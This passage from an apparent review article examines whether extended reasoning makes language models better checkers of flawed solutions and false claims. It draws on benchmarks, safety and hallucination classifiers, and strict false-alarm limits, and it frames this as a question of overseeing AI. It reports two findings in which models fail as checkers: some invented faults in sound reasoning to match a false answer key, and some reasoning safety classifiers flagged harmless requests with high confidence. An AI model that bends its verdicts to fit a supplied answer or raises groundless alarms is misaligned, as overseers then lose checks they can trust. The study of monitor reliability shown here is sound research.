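OpenAI's o3 clearly led on the medical, science and programming tests. The longer version of the paper, which tested slightly older models, gives figures that partly explain why GPT-4o had a competitive verdict score but fell behind at naming errors in science solutions. The table converts that version's GPQA Diamond Plus results into catch rates and false alarm rates.

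| Model | Verdict F1 | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Error named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.700 | 92% | 42% | 65% |
| o3-mini | 0.695 | 96% | 45% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 0.691 | 75% | 34% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.582 | 68% | 46% | 31% |

GPT-4o and o3-mini have almost the same F1, but GPT-4o flagged far fewer of the flawed solutions. It named the right error in about 55% of those it flagged, compared with 65% for o3-mini. If GPT-4o had flagged as many as o3-mini and still named errors at its own rate, its naming score would have been about 52%. Roughly half of the gap in naming scores comes from missed flaws, a difference not visible in the F1 scores, and the rest comes from GPT-4o naming the right error less often in the solutions it flagged.

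The ranking also changed with the subject. On law, o3-mini identified the error in 46% of flawed sentences, compared with 82% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because the law set has just ten questions, o3-mini's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 65%.

FindTheFlaws compares different models rather than the same model with and without extended reasoning, so o3's lead over GPT-4o can't be attributed to extended reasoning alone. o3 was trained to reason at length and GPT-4o was not, but the two also differ in many other ways. The study also has no direct-answering condition. Its standard prompt told models to write out a step-by-step evaluation before the verdict, and the researchers removed that instruction for o3, which reasons anyway. They leave long chains of thought to future work.

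### Which step is the false one?

In most tests of whether a model can locate errors, it has to find only the first one. Zheng and colleagues explain this rule with a solution that gives *x* = 2 when *x* is really 3. Later steps may apply valid algebra to the wrong value, so it is debatable whether they are correct, and the rule avoids having to decide.

The rule also discards information. *ProJudge* (2025) includes solutions with as many as eight wrong steps. Under this rule, a checker that finds the last seven but misses the first gets no credit for localisation.

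Tests that label every step need a rule for steps that rely on an earlier error. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) counts a later step as a propagated error if it relies on an earlier false claim, and as correct if it rejects that claim or does not use it. Under this rule, steps 3, 4 and 5 of the van solution are all wrong. Under a second rule, where each step is judged by its own reasoning, only step 3 is wrong. A checker that flagged all three steps would be perfect under the first rule but have two false alarms under the second.

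Even the location of the first error depends on what counts as an error. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution. Yeadon and colleagues do not call a plausible claim false just because it lacks support, and they allow a solution to try an approach and then abandon it. Small changes in a solution's wording can also change where the first error falls. If step 2 of the van solution said that each leg is half the distance "and so counts equally", some experts would mark step 2 as the first error and others step 3.

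*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* gives a medical example of an error that surfaces several steps late, in a solution about a boy with type 1 diabetes. The researchers inserted the error in step 2, which makes an unsupported claim about the cause. Steps 3 and 4 describe the immune system correctly. Step 5 then mentions cells that produce furosemide, a diuretic, instead of insulin. A checker that read forwards flagged step 5, so it got no credit for localisation. But step 5 is false, and an overseer who read the checker's report would still learn that something was wrong with the argument.

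The method in that paper tries to trace an error back to its origin by asking two questions about each step *i*:

*I*ᵢ = 1 if step *i* follows from the problem and the earlier steps, otherwise 0

*O*ᵢ = 1 if step *i* supports the step after it, otherwise 0

An ordinary forward checker reports the first step where *I*ᵢ = 0. The new method also investigates steps where *I*ᵢ = 1 but *O*ᵢ = 0, which look fine until the next step. It breaks these passages into smaller pieces and checks them again. It then lists up to five steps where the error might have started, rewrites each one, and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency.

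On medical reasoning, the method raised the share of errors that Qwen2.5-32B located from 28% to 40%, but the false alarm rate also rose, from 18% to 29%. The method helped more on longer solutions. On an arithmetic task with adjustable length, it scored 98% on the shortest problems, compared with 99% for the forward checker, and 57% on the longest, compared with 47%.

### When experts disagree

Experts agree fairly well on whether a solution contains an error, but much less on where it is. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators marked the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43% on which step it was in. A checker as good as these annotators might therefore score only about 43% at locating errors when graded against one annotator's labels.

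For the main study, the team combined labels from physicists with labels from a debate between two models, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. Where the physicists and the models both named a step, they chose the same one 51% of the time. The tested checkers located 26% of all errors on average, and 38% on the 19 solutions where the physicists, the models and the final label all agreed on the step. Ambiguous labels probably account for part of that difference, although errors that everyone agrees on may also be easier to find.

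Counting answers that are one step off as correct does not solve the problem. Doing so raised the checkers' average score by 11 percentage points, but it raised the score expected from choosing steps at random by 14 points.

Another option is to discard disputed cases. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts with doctoral-level mathematics, and added up to two more until three agreed. They dropped the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three experts had agreed on only 67% for school-level problems and 48% for the hardest problems. The experts also had reference solutions, which an overseer of advanced AI might not have. As with the ambiguous sentences in CELS, discarding disputed cases gives cleaner labels but removes many of the errors that matter most to oversight.

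Wrong labels can also hide a benefit of reasoning. Suppose that 10% of the solutions labelled flawed are really sound, and 10% of those labelled sound are really flawed. A checker that never raises a false alarm catches 60% of real flaws when it answers directly and 80% when it reasons first. Its measured catch rates would be 54% and 72%, so the gain would appear to be 18 percentage points instead of 20. Its measured false alarm rates would be 6% and 8%, though the extra false alarms would be real errors that the experts had missed.

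### Right verdicts without finding the error

A checker can often reach the right verdict by looking only at the final answer. To test how much this matters, Yeadon and colleagues had eight models check the same physics solutions with and without a trusted answer key. With the key, the average catch rate rose from 62% to 84%, and the average false alarm rate fell from 35% to 24%. The models improved less at locating the errors. The table shows where they placed their flags on the 107 flawed solutions.

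| Position of the flag | Without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first error | 15% | 11% |
| On the first error | 26% | 38% |
| After the first error | 21% | 35% |
| No flag | 38% | 17% |

The extra catches came from solutions with wrong answers. On the 24 solutions with a right answer but faulty reasoning, the catch rate fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. A program that only compared the final answer with the key would catch 78% of the flawed solutions with no false alarms.

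The team then gave seven of the models false answer keys. When the key matched a solution's wrong answer, the share of these solutions that the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. The models now passed 55% of the errors they had located exactly without a key. Even strong checkers were affected. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions without a key but 19% with the false one. When a false key contradicted a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the new flags the models invented a fault in a step inside the argument to fit the key.

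Official answer keys can also contain errors that no one planted. The same researchers closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and judged 16 of the official answers to be wrong or flawed in their physics. They corrected the answers to the affected questions they kept.

A model that remembers a question's answer from its training data can compare a solution against that answer instead of checking the reasoning. Several parts of FindTheFlaws are built on public question sets, including MedQA, TheoremQA and GPQA. Recchia and colleagues checked that answers to the medical questions did not appear on the first page of Google results, and they kept examples from GPQA Diamond Plus out of their paper. These precautions cannot rule out that a model saw the original questions. Scoring a model on whether it names the false step gives some protection, because knowing the right answer does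 not by itself reveal which step is false.

New problems offer stronger protection because a model may know the type of problem but cannot have memorised the numbers. Gull and colleagues wrote 150 engineering templates, each a program that picks realistic values and produces a new problem with its full solution. The program calculates every intermediate value, so the researchers know what each should be. Three experts approved every template, and in a blind review they rejected every defect the researchers had planted.

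Naming scores are difficult to assign because a grader must decide whether the checker's description and the expert's refer to the same error. Recchia and colleagues used a Claude Sonnet model for this, so a Claude model graded other Claude models. They acknowledge that it may favor certain styles of explanation. The grading prompt required both descriptions to mention the same errors explicitly, so a checker that found a real error missing from the expert's description would fail.

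Models also score close to the maximum on some of these tests. On the Python650 programs, the best model's verdict score was 0.981 and the human score was 0.984. If a model already scores that high when answering directly, extended reasoning can barely improve the result, and a null result would be weak evidence about harder claims. The physics solutions leave more room for improvement. Without an answer key, Claude Fable 5 had the best balance of catches and false alarms among the eight checkers, but it still missed 27% of the flawed solutions.

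## Better detection or only more suspicion

A checker that flags every claim catches 100% of the false ones but is useless. Reasoning could raise a model's catch rate just by making it flag more claims, true and false alike, so a higher catch rate doesn't prove that reasoning helps the model tell false claims from true ones.

The simplest correction is to subtract the false alarms:

informedness = catch rate − false alarm rate

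Informedness is 1 for a checker that separates true and false claims perfectly, and 0 for one that flags everything, flags nothing or guesses. In the previous section's figures for science solutions, GPT-4o and o3-mini had almost the same F1 score, but GPT-4o's informedness was 0.41 and o3-mini's was 0.51. Statisticians call informedness Youden's J, and researchers also use it to choose a classifier's cutoff for flagging. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), for instance, sets its cutoff where J is highest.

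### When few claims are false

Suppose a report contains 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false. The numbers here are invented.

| | Direct answering | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 12 of 20 (60%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| True claims flagged | about 20 of 980 (2%) | 147 of 980 (15%) |
| Informedness | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Share of flags that are right | 38% | 11% |

Reasoning raises informedness, but a person who follows up the flags now finds a real error about once in nine attempts instead of more than once in three. The share of flags that are right depends on the base rate, *p*, which is the share of all claims that are false:

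share of flags that are right = *p* × catch rate / [*p* × catch rate + (1 − *p*) × false alarm rate]

If half of the claims were false, 97% and 86% of the same two checkers' flags would be correct. In many test sets, about half of the claims are false, so a checker that looks precise on a test may produce mostly false alarms on a carefully written report, where few claims are false. False alarms also accumulate over the steps of a long argument and over the logs of AI agents.

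The more suspicious checker may still be the better choice. It catches six more false claims but raises about 127 more false alarms, or roughly 21 for each extra catch. It is worth using if missing a false claim is more than 21 times as bad as investigating a true one. The claims it accepts are also less likely to be false (about 0.2%, compared with 0.8% for direct answering).

### Two points on one curve

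Many checkers can score each claim by how likely it is to be false and flag the claims that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. Guessing produces a straight diagonal line from the point where the checker flags nothing to the point where it flags everything, and informedness is the curve's height above that line at a given threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen false claim scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

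Reasoning can raise the catch rate in two ways. It can move the checker along its existing curve, which makes it more suspicious, or it can lift the curve, which makes it better at detection. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human judgement, gives each its own measure. Sensitivity, *d*′, describes how well the checker separates the two kinds of claim, and the criterion, *c*, describes how much evidence it needs before it flags one:

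*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In the invented example, *d*′ is 2.31 for direct answering and 2.32 for reasoning, while *c* falls from 0.90 to −0.12. By this measure, reasoning has made the checker more likely to flag any claim, true or false, but hardly any better at telling them apart. If the direct checker lowered its threshold until it flagged 15% of true claims, it too would catch about 90% of the false ones.

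Informedness rose because it varies along the curve, and the second point is close to where it peaks. So although informedness is zero for a checker that flags everything, it can rise when only the threshold changes. The calculation of *d*′ also has a weakness, because it assumes that the scores of true and false claims form bell curves of equal width.

A more direct comparison holds the false alarm rate constant. Researchers set each checker's threshold so that it flags, say, 1% of true claims, and then compare what share of false claims each checker catches. This requires checkers that score each claim, or at least several versions of a checker that differ in how readily they flag claims.

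Wording alone can change how suspicious a model is. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI. Changing the order of the answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average and sensitivity by 0.16. Adding a sentence about the base rate moved them by 0.42 and 0.13. If two prompts differ in more than whether they ask for reasoning, the other differences may therefore change the catch rate. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that calibration error, a common measure of the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, cannot distinguish a difference in sensitivity from a difference in criterion.

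### Catch rates at 1% false alarms

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, EACL 2026), from Apple and the University of Maryland, compared classifiers with and without reasoning under strict limits on false alarms.

The experiments used two tasks. In safety detection, a model decides whether a user's prompt or an AI's response is unsafe. In hallucination detection, it reads a question, some source text and an answer, and decides whether the text supports the answer. The second task is closer to finding false sub-claims.

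Five of the 11 models were standard Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Three were reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The other three had extra training for one of the tasks: the hallucination detectors Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B, and a Llama-3-8B safety classifier that the researchers trained themselves. To turn reasoning off, the researchers asked the standard models for only a label and gave the reasoning models an empty thinking section.

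To get a score, they wrote the beginning of the model's answer for it, stopping where the label would come. They then read the probabilities that the model assigned to the two possible labels. For safety:

score = *P*(Unsafe) / [*P*(Safe) + *P*(Unsafe)]

When reasoning was on, the researchers let the model finish reasoning and then added the same beginning of an answer. For each dataset, they set the threshold to allow at most 1% false alarms, then averaged the catch rates, weighted by dataset size. The table shows some of the results. The accuracy figures use the default threshold of 0.5.

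| Model | Task | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Catch rate at 1% false alarms, direct | Catch rate at 1% false alarms, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, trained for safety | Safety | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Safety | 80.5% | 81.8% | 36.1% | 24.1% |
| QwQ-32B | Safety | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| Lynx-8B | Hallucination | 71.9% | 83.0% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
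| QwQ-32B | Hallucination | 81.4% | 85.8% | 51.8% | 39.2% |
| K2-Think | Hallucination | 83.1% | 85.7% | 54.4% | 53.3% |

Across all models and tasks, reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 of 19 comparisons but lowered the average catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate in all 19. Some of these drops were small, as with K2-Think on hallucinations.

Looser limits separate the two tasks. The next table gives catch rates for the trained safety classifier and Lynx-8B.

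| False alarm limit | Safety, direct | Safety, reasoning | Hallucination, direct | Hallucination, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40.0% | 13.8% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| 3% | 54.8% | 32.2% | 53.8% | 53.0% |
| 5% | 62.6% | 46.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

For hallucination detection, the curves with and without reasoning cross at a false-alarm rate between 3% and 5%. At a 15% false-alarm rate, Lynx-8B caught 77.9% of hallucinations with reasoning and 71.6% without. Reasoning raised the area under its curve from 0.84 to 0.88, so it improved detection overall, though not at the strictest thresholds.

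On safety, reasoning raised the classifier's accuracy but lowered the area under its curve from 0.88 to 0.86. Most of the accuracy gain seems to come from where the default threshold fell. On one OpenAI dataset, the classifier was 66.6% accurate without reasoning, but the area under its curve was 0.95. It ranked the texts very well, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Reasoning raised its accuracy there to 81.4% and lowered the area to 0.92. Moving the threshold would probably have raised its accuracy without reasoning.

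Results also differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. HaluEval, one of the six hallucination datasets, seems to make up about two-thirds of the weight. If each dataset were weighted equally, QwQ-32B's catch rate at 1% false alarms would be 29.7% without reasoning and 28.8% with it. Lynx-8B would still do about 10 points worse with reasoning.

On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, reasoning raised the share of errors QwQ-32B caught from 26.6% to 70.6% at a 1% false-alarm rate. On DROP, whose questions require operations such as counting and arithmetic, reasoning raised the model's area under the ROC curve from 0.58, barely better than guessing, to 0.83. The model caught about 7% of errors on DROP with or without reasoning at a 1% false-alarm rate, but at 15% reasoning raised the share from 22% to 48%. DROP is closer to a multi-step argument than the safety datasets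 are, and reasoning clearly helped the model detect errors there when the limit on false alarms was loose.

### Why confident mistakes cost so much

Chegini and colleagues attribute the losses to reasoning that drives confidence to extremes. Without reasoning, the trained safety classifier gave middling scores to many texts, including many it misclassified. With reasoning, it scored most texts below 0.1 or above 0.9 and was as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

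One harmless prompt was a request for a script for a short YouTube video about making money with AI tools. The researchers stopped the model's reasoning after every token and read the model's score. It began at 9% unsafe and dropped to almost zero as the model described the topic. It then climbed as the model suggested the idea might attract people vulnerable to scams, and finished at 99%. Averaged over many false alarms, scores followed a similar upward path. Part of that rise comes from selection, because a case counts as a false alarm only if its score ends above 50%, but selection doesn't explain why so many scores ended near 100%.

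Suppose a test contains 1,000 true claims and the false alarm limit is 1%. The threshold has to exclude all but ten of them. If 50 true claims score above 0.99, it has to be high enough to exclude 40 of those, and it will also exclude many false claims with similar scores. As Na (2026) points out in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, the catch rate at a fixed false alarm rate depends only on how the scores rank the cases, so stretching the scale doesn't affect it. Detections are lost when confident mistakes rank among the correct detections or above them.

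How researchers obtain the score changes the result. Chegini and colleagues also had QwQ-32B rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on the safety datasets.

| Source of the score | Catch rate at 1% false alarms, direct | Catch rate at 1% false alarms, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning helped when models stated their confidence, but with or without reasoning, stated confidence did worse than direct answering with token probabilities. On several datasets the catch rate was zero. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers, and if more than 1% of safe texts share the highest number, no threshold can separate them from unsafe texts with the same number. Anyone who cannot see token probabilities and must rely on a checker's stated confidence has this problem. When the prompt asked for a confidence figure, the catch rate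 for reasoning with token probabilities also rose, from 8.1% in the main experiment to 16.8%, so the size of the loss depends partly on the prompt.

Other changes to the prompt helped but didn't remove the loss. When the prompt told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its catch rate with reasoning on one dataset rose from 21.5% to 40.1%, but direct answering still did better overall. Asking Llama-3-8B to list reasons on both sides before deciding raised its catch rate on another dataset from 15.9% to about 21%, compared with 44.0% for direct answering.

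The most successful repair was to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores. With averaging, QwQ-32B caught 58.0% of hallucinations at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 51.8% for direct answering and 39.2% for reasoning, and its accuracy was as high as with reasoning alone. The imitation of DeepSeek-R1 caught 55.9% with averaging, compared with 51.3% for direct answering and 35.0% for reasoning. Averaging probably works because the two modes make different mistakes. For example, a safe text that scores 0.99 with reasoning and 0.09 without it averages 0.54, while an unsafe text that scores 0.99 and 0.80 averages about 0.90. On safety, however, averaging gave little or no improvement over direct answering. Qwen2.5-32B caught 33.0% with averaging and 36.1% with direct answering.

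### Repeats with newer models

All the models in *Reasoning's Razor* are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the closest replications use even smaller ones. Na compared a reasoning safety model of about one billion parameters with a newer 395-million-parameter classifier that outputs only a label. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the reasoning model caught 10.1% of harmful texts and the classifier caught 44.8%, though the gap may come from other differences in their designs rather than from reasoning. In a fairer comparison, Na trained the same Llama-3.2-1B model with and without reasoning, and the F1 scores were almost identical (81.35 and 81.42).

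*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), a follow-up on models that also read images, found a similar concentration of scores. A reasoning model with three billion parameters placed 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. At a 1% false alarm rate, its catch rate fell to about a tenth of its usual level.

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested commercial Gemini, Claude and GPT models as detectors of malicious prompts. Thinking didn't improve any model's F1 score. But the models had only a small thinking budget or a low effort setting. The comparison also used a single threshold of 0.5, so it doesn't show whether thinking helps under a strict limit on false positives.

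Nobody seems to have repeated this directly on the strongest 2026 models. An exact repeat would be difficult because it would need a model that provides its token probabilities and still lets users turn thinking off.

The results may also apply more to safety detection than to sub-claims. Na argues that harmful content is usually visible in the text, which leaves little for reasoning to work out. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that reasoning helped AI judges in mathematics and coding, where they had to check intermediate steps, and hurt when it brought in irrelevant considerations. The talk of scams in the YouTube example looks like one of these irrelevant considerations.

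### Claims with a true part and a false part

*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on claims that are closer to subtly false. Each claim has a prominent part that the evidence supports and a less prominent part that it contradicts. For example, a claim might say that a drug had a 42% response rate, the highest of any group that lost fewer than ten patients. The 42% appears in one cell of a table, but a reader has to combine two columns to discover that another such group did better. A checker that looks up only the 42% will accept the claim.

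The researchers started with true claims about clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. For each claim, GPT-5-mini identified the individual facts and the conclusions that combine them. It then changed one conclusion to make it false and left the facts alone. People removed ambiguous cases and claims that were still true, which left about 200 of these mixed claims for each type of evidence.

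All eight commercial models caught fewer mixed claims than ordinary false claims on every type of evidence. The table gives results for four of them on clinical trials. The false alarm rates come from ordinary true claims, and the informedness figures are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | False alarm rate | Catch rate, ordinary false claims | Catch rate, mixed claims | Informedness, mixed claims |
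|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 94% | 89% | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24% | 92% | 86% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 14% | 87% | 74% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 85% | 73% | 0.45 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught many more mixed claims than Gemini 3.0 Flash, but it also rejected more true claims, so its informedness was nearly the same. On charts, Claude caught 83% of the mixed claims and Gemini caught 61%, but Claude's false alarm rate was 47% and Gemini's was 24%, so both had an informedness of 0.36.

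Liu and colleagues then tried to make Gemini more or less suspicious. One prompt told it to accept a claim unless the evidence contradicted it, and another told it to reject a claim unless the evidence supported every part. Two further prompts also told it to list the sub-claims first. With the original prompt, this gave five points on a smooth ROC curve from the most permissive to the strictest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lay on the same curve, and the stricter prompts moved Gemini towards it.

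Listing the sub-claims made Gemini more permissive under the permissive rule and stricter under the strict one. If Gemini had used the list to find the false part, the point should have risen above the curve. Even under the strictest prompt, Gemini's catch rate for mixed claims stayed below its rate for ordinary false ones.

The researchers conclude that differences between model families reflect the threshold rather than ability. That is well supported for Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not for every model in the table. GPT-5.4 has a higher catch rate and a lower false alarm rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-4o-mini is worse than Gemini on both, so those two models probably lie on different curves.

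Training had much the same effect as prompting. Training Qwen3-8B on mixed claims, with both example solutions and reinforcement learning, made it reject more claims of every kind but did not improve its reasoning. Supplying the individual facts made no consistent difference, but supplying the intermediate conclusions that combined them raised the catch rate on all three types of evidence. The models seem to have had trouble combining facts rather than finding them.

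This study ran all its Qwen3 models in thinking mode and did not compare models with reasoning on and off. Even the 32-billion-parameter version caught only 73% of mixed false claims about clinical trials, compared with 94% of ordinary ones.

### Reasoning models and truth bias

People tend to believe what others tell them, which psychologists call truth bias. In the ICML 2025 workshop paper *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur measured this bias in language models as the share of statements a model judges truthful. They gave models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, and asked which writers were lying. Averaged over three prompts, the reasoning models judged 59% of the reviews truthful and the non-reasoning models 71%.

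A lower truth bias can mean better detection or only more suspicion. Because half of the reviews were fake, the published accuracy and truth bias are enough to calculate catch rates and false alarm rates. The table shows these rates for the prompt that warned a text might be deceptive.

| Developer | Model | Reasoning model? | Truth bias | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
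| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | No | 93% | 12% | 2% | 0.10 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Yes | 50% | 75% | 26% | 0.49 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 66% | 43% | 26% | 0.17 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 29% | 81% | 62% | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | No | 54% | 47% | 46% | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Yes | 69% | 42% | 20% | 0.22 |

OpenAI's o3 was more suspicious than GPT-4.1 and much better at detection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught almost twice as many fake reviews as Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it also flagged most of the genuine ones, so nearly all of the difference came from greater suspicion. DeepSeek's R1 was less suspicious than V3 and better at detection, because it had far fewer false alarms. With only 100 reviews of each kind, the difference in detection between the Claude models could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the OpenAI models could not.

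The prompt also had a large effect. With neutral wording, Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught 53% of the fake reviews and flagged 14% of the genuine ones. The warning about deception raised its catch rate by about 28 points and its false alarm rate by about 48, so its informedness fell from 0.39 to 0.19. R1's advantage over V3 disappeared under the neutral prompt.

Each pair also contains two different models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Fake hotel reviews are an unusual test because a model has no facts to check and has to judge from the writing.

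Newer reasoning models still accept false premises too often. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* tested models on mathematics problems whose conditions contradict one another. GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, went along with the false premise in 36% of all cases and in 70% of the cases the researchers judged it competent to handle. Both figures are miss rates, which a model could lower by calling more problems contradictory, including sound ones.

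## The same model with more and less reasoning

Reasoning models tend to find more errors than other models, but their extra training may account for part of the difference, as with o3 and GPT-4o. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tested two models of the same size, built from the same base model, on checking the mathematics solutions in ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 45.0, and a model trained to imitate many of DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 75.5. Because of that extra training, it is unclear how much of the 30-point gap comes from the longer text. Experiments that keep a model's weights fixed and change only how much it writes give better evidence, but there are few of them.

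### From early failures to ProcessBench

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) found that leading models struggled to find even unambiguous mistakes in chains of reasoning, but could often fix a mistake once told where it was. On ProcessBench, a test of locating errors that Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 and GPT-4o scored 61.9. The gap was 14 points on school-level problems and 29 points on the hardest competition problems. But *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models still failed to locate errors in students' solutions, even when they could see a reference solution.

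ProcessBench scores combine two quantities. Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions in which the checker names the first wrong step, and *s* the share of sound solutions that it accepts. The score is their harmonic mean:

location F1 = 2*as* / (*a* + *s*)

A checker that flags everything or flags nothing scores 0. The false alarm rate is 1 − *s*, but *a* is lower than the catch rate because flagging the wrong step does not count toward *a*.

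QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, correctly identified the wrong step in one ProcessBench solution. The problem asks for a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 with cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then claims that cos *θ* = cos(180° − *θ*), which leads to 28 instead of 152. The claim is easy to accept because the same rule holds for sines. The model went through several related identities without reaching a conclusion, then tried *θ* = 30° and found that the rule fails, because cos 150° = −cos 30°.

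Newer models do not score higher on ProcessBench than o1-mini did. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 80.1 for GPT-5.5, 81.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 84.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, all with thinking on. These models are unlikely to be worse at mathematics than o1-mini. Differences in prompts and settings may explain the lower scores, and some of the remaining apparent mistakes may be errors in the benchmark's labels. Either way, ProcessBench probably no longer separates strong checkers well.

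### Seven models with thinking off and on

LSR-Ben extends the ProcessBench task to science and logic. It contains 3,595 solutions by 15 models, averaging 13.7 steps each. Three annotators looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and Sun and colleagues kept only solutions on which at least two annotators agreed. Sun and colleagues then ran seven checkers with thinking off and on, using the "xhigh" effort setting for GPT-5.5 and "high" for Gemini.

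The table shows location F1 with thinking off, then on. The last column shows the average change across the seven models. In inductive problems, the model has to find a rule that fits some examples. In abductive problems it has to find the cause of an observation, and in analogical problems, the story most similar to a given one.

| Field | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Mean change |
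|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | 61.1 → 73.8 | 76.0 → 75.6 | 67.5 → 71.2 | 32.1 → 49.1 | 32.2 → 44.6 | 37.0 → 50.9 | 31.1 → 45.6 | +10.5 |
| Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 72.7 → 80.1 | 83.4 → 84.4 | 79.8 → 81.0 | 65.9 → 76.5 | 59.4 → 76.0 | 59.3 → 75.7 | 54.1 → 73.6 | +10.4 |
| Physics | 52.7 → 67.2 | 67.6 → 69.2 | 61.5 → 62.2 | 40.1 → 47.9 | 38.9 → 49.9 | 31.1 → 46.1 | 26.9 → 45.1 | +9.8 |
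| Chemistry | 43.7 → 52.1 | 55.3 → 56.5 | 50.3 → 53.6 | 26.3 → 44.0 | 29.0 → 37.5 | 25.6 → 36.0 | 22.0 → 35.8 | +9.0 |
| Computer science | 57.0 → 62.3 | 69.4 → 72.0 | 58.5 → 59.5 | 35.0 → 47.6 | 29.3 → 47.3 | 35.7 → 38.2 | 27.5 → 34.8 | +7.0 |
| Deductive | 35.2 → 43.0 | 48.3 → 50.1 | 44.9 → 41.0 | 34.0 → 39.4 | 28.2 → 40.2 | 29.9 → 36.0 | 24.4 → 25.0 | +4.3 |
| Biology | 47.3 → 58.1 | 61.6 → 62.8 | 49.9 → 51.0 | 41.7 → 44.0 | 38.1 → 45.1 | 37.5 → 39.0 | 35.1 → 35.9 | +3.5 |
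| Mixed logic | 60.6 → 63.0 | 69.0 → 67.7 | 52.3 → 54.6 | 45.6 → 46.2 | 39.6 → 47.3 | 41.9 → 47.9 | 39.4 → 36.5 | +2.1 |
| Abductive | 54.4 → 69.7 | 71.3 → 73.0 | 71.4 → 73.1 | 22.0 → 32.9 | 24.7 → 16.4 | 19.9 → 13.9 | 19.0 → 5.8 | +0.3 |
| Analogical | 38.6 → 40.7 | 55.2 → 52.5 | 42.2 → 44.2 | 53.5 → 57.3 | 50.0 → 52.1 | 52.1 → 49.9 | 37.9 → 28.4 | −0.6 |
| Average without mathematics | 50.1 → 58.9 | 63.8 → 64.4 | 55.4 → 56.7 | 36.7 → 45.4 | 34.4 → 42.3 | 34.5 → 39.8 | 29.3 → 32.5 | +5.1 |

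Every model's average rose with more reasoning. The gains were largest in fields where a checker can redo a step and compare results. In chemistry, for example, 47% of the labelled errors are miscalculations. In biology, 44% involve false outside knowledge, and reasoning helps with those only if the model can recall the right fact.

With thinking off, some models missed calculation errors more often than other types. GPT-5.5 missed 43% of calculation errors but only 11–17% of factual, knowledge and logical ones. Kimi K2 also did worst on calculations, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did not, missing 19% of them. The researchers did not repeat this breakdown with thinking on, so it doesn't show whether reasoning helps models catch calculation errors in particular.

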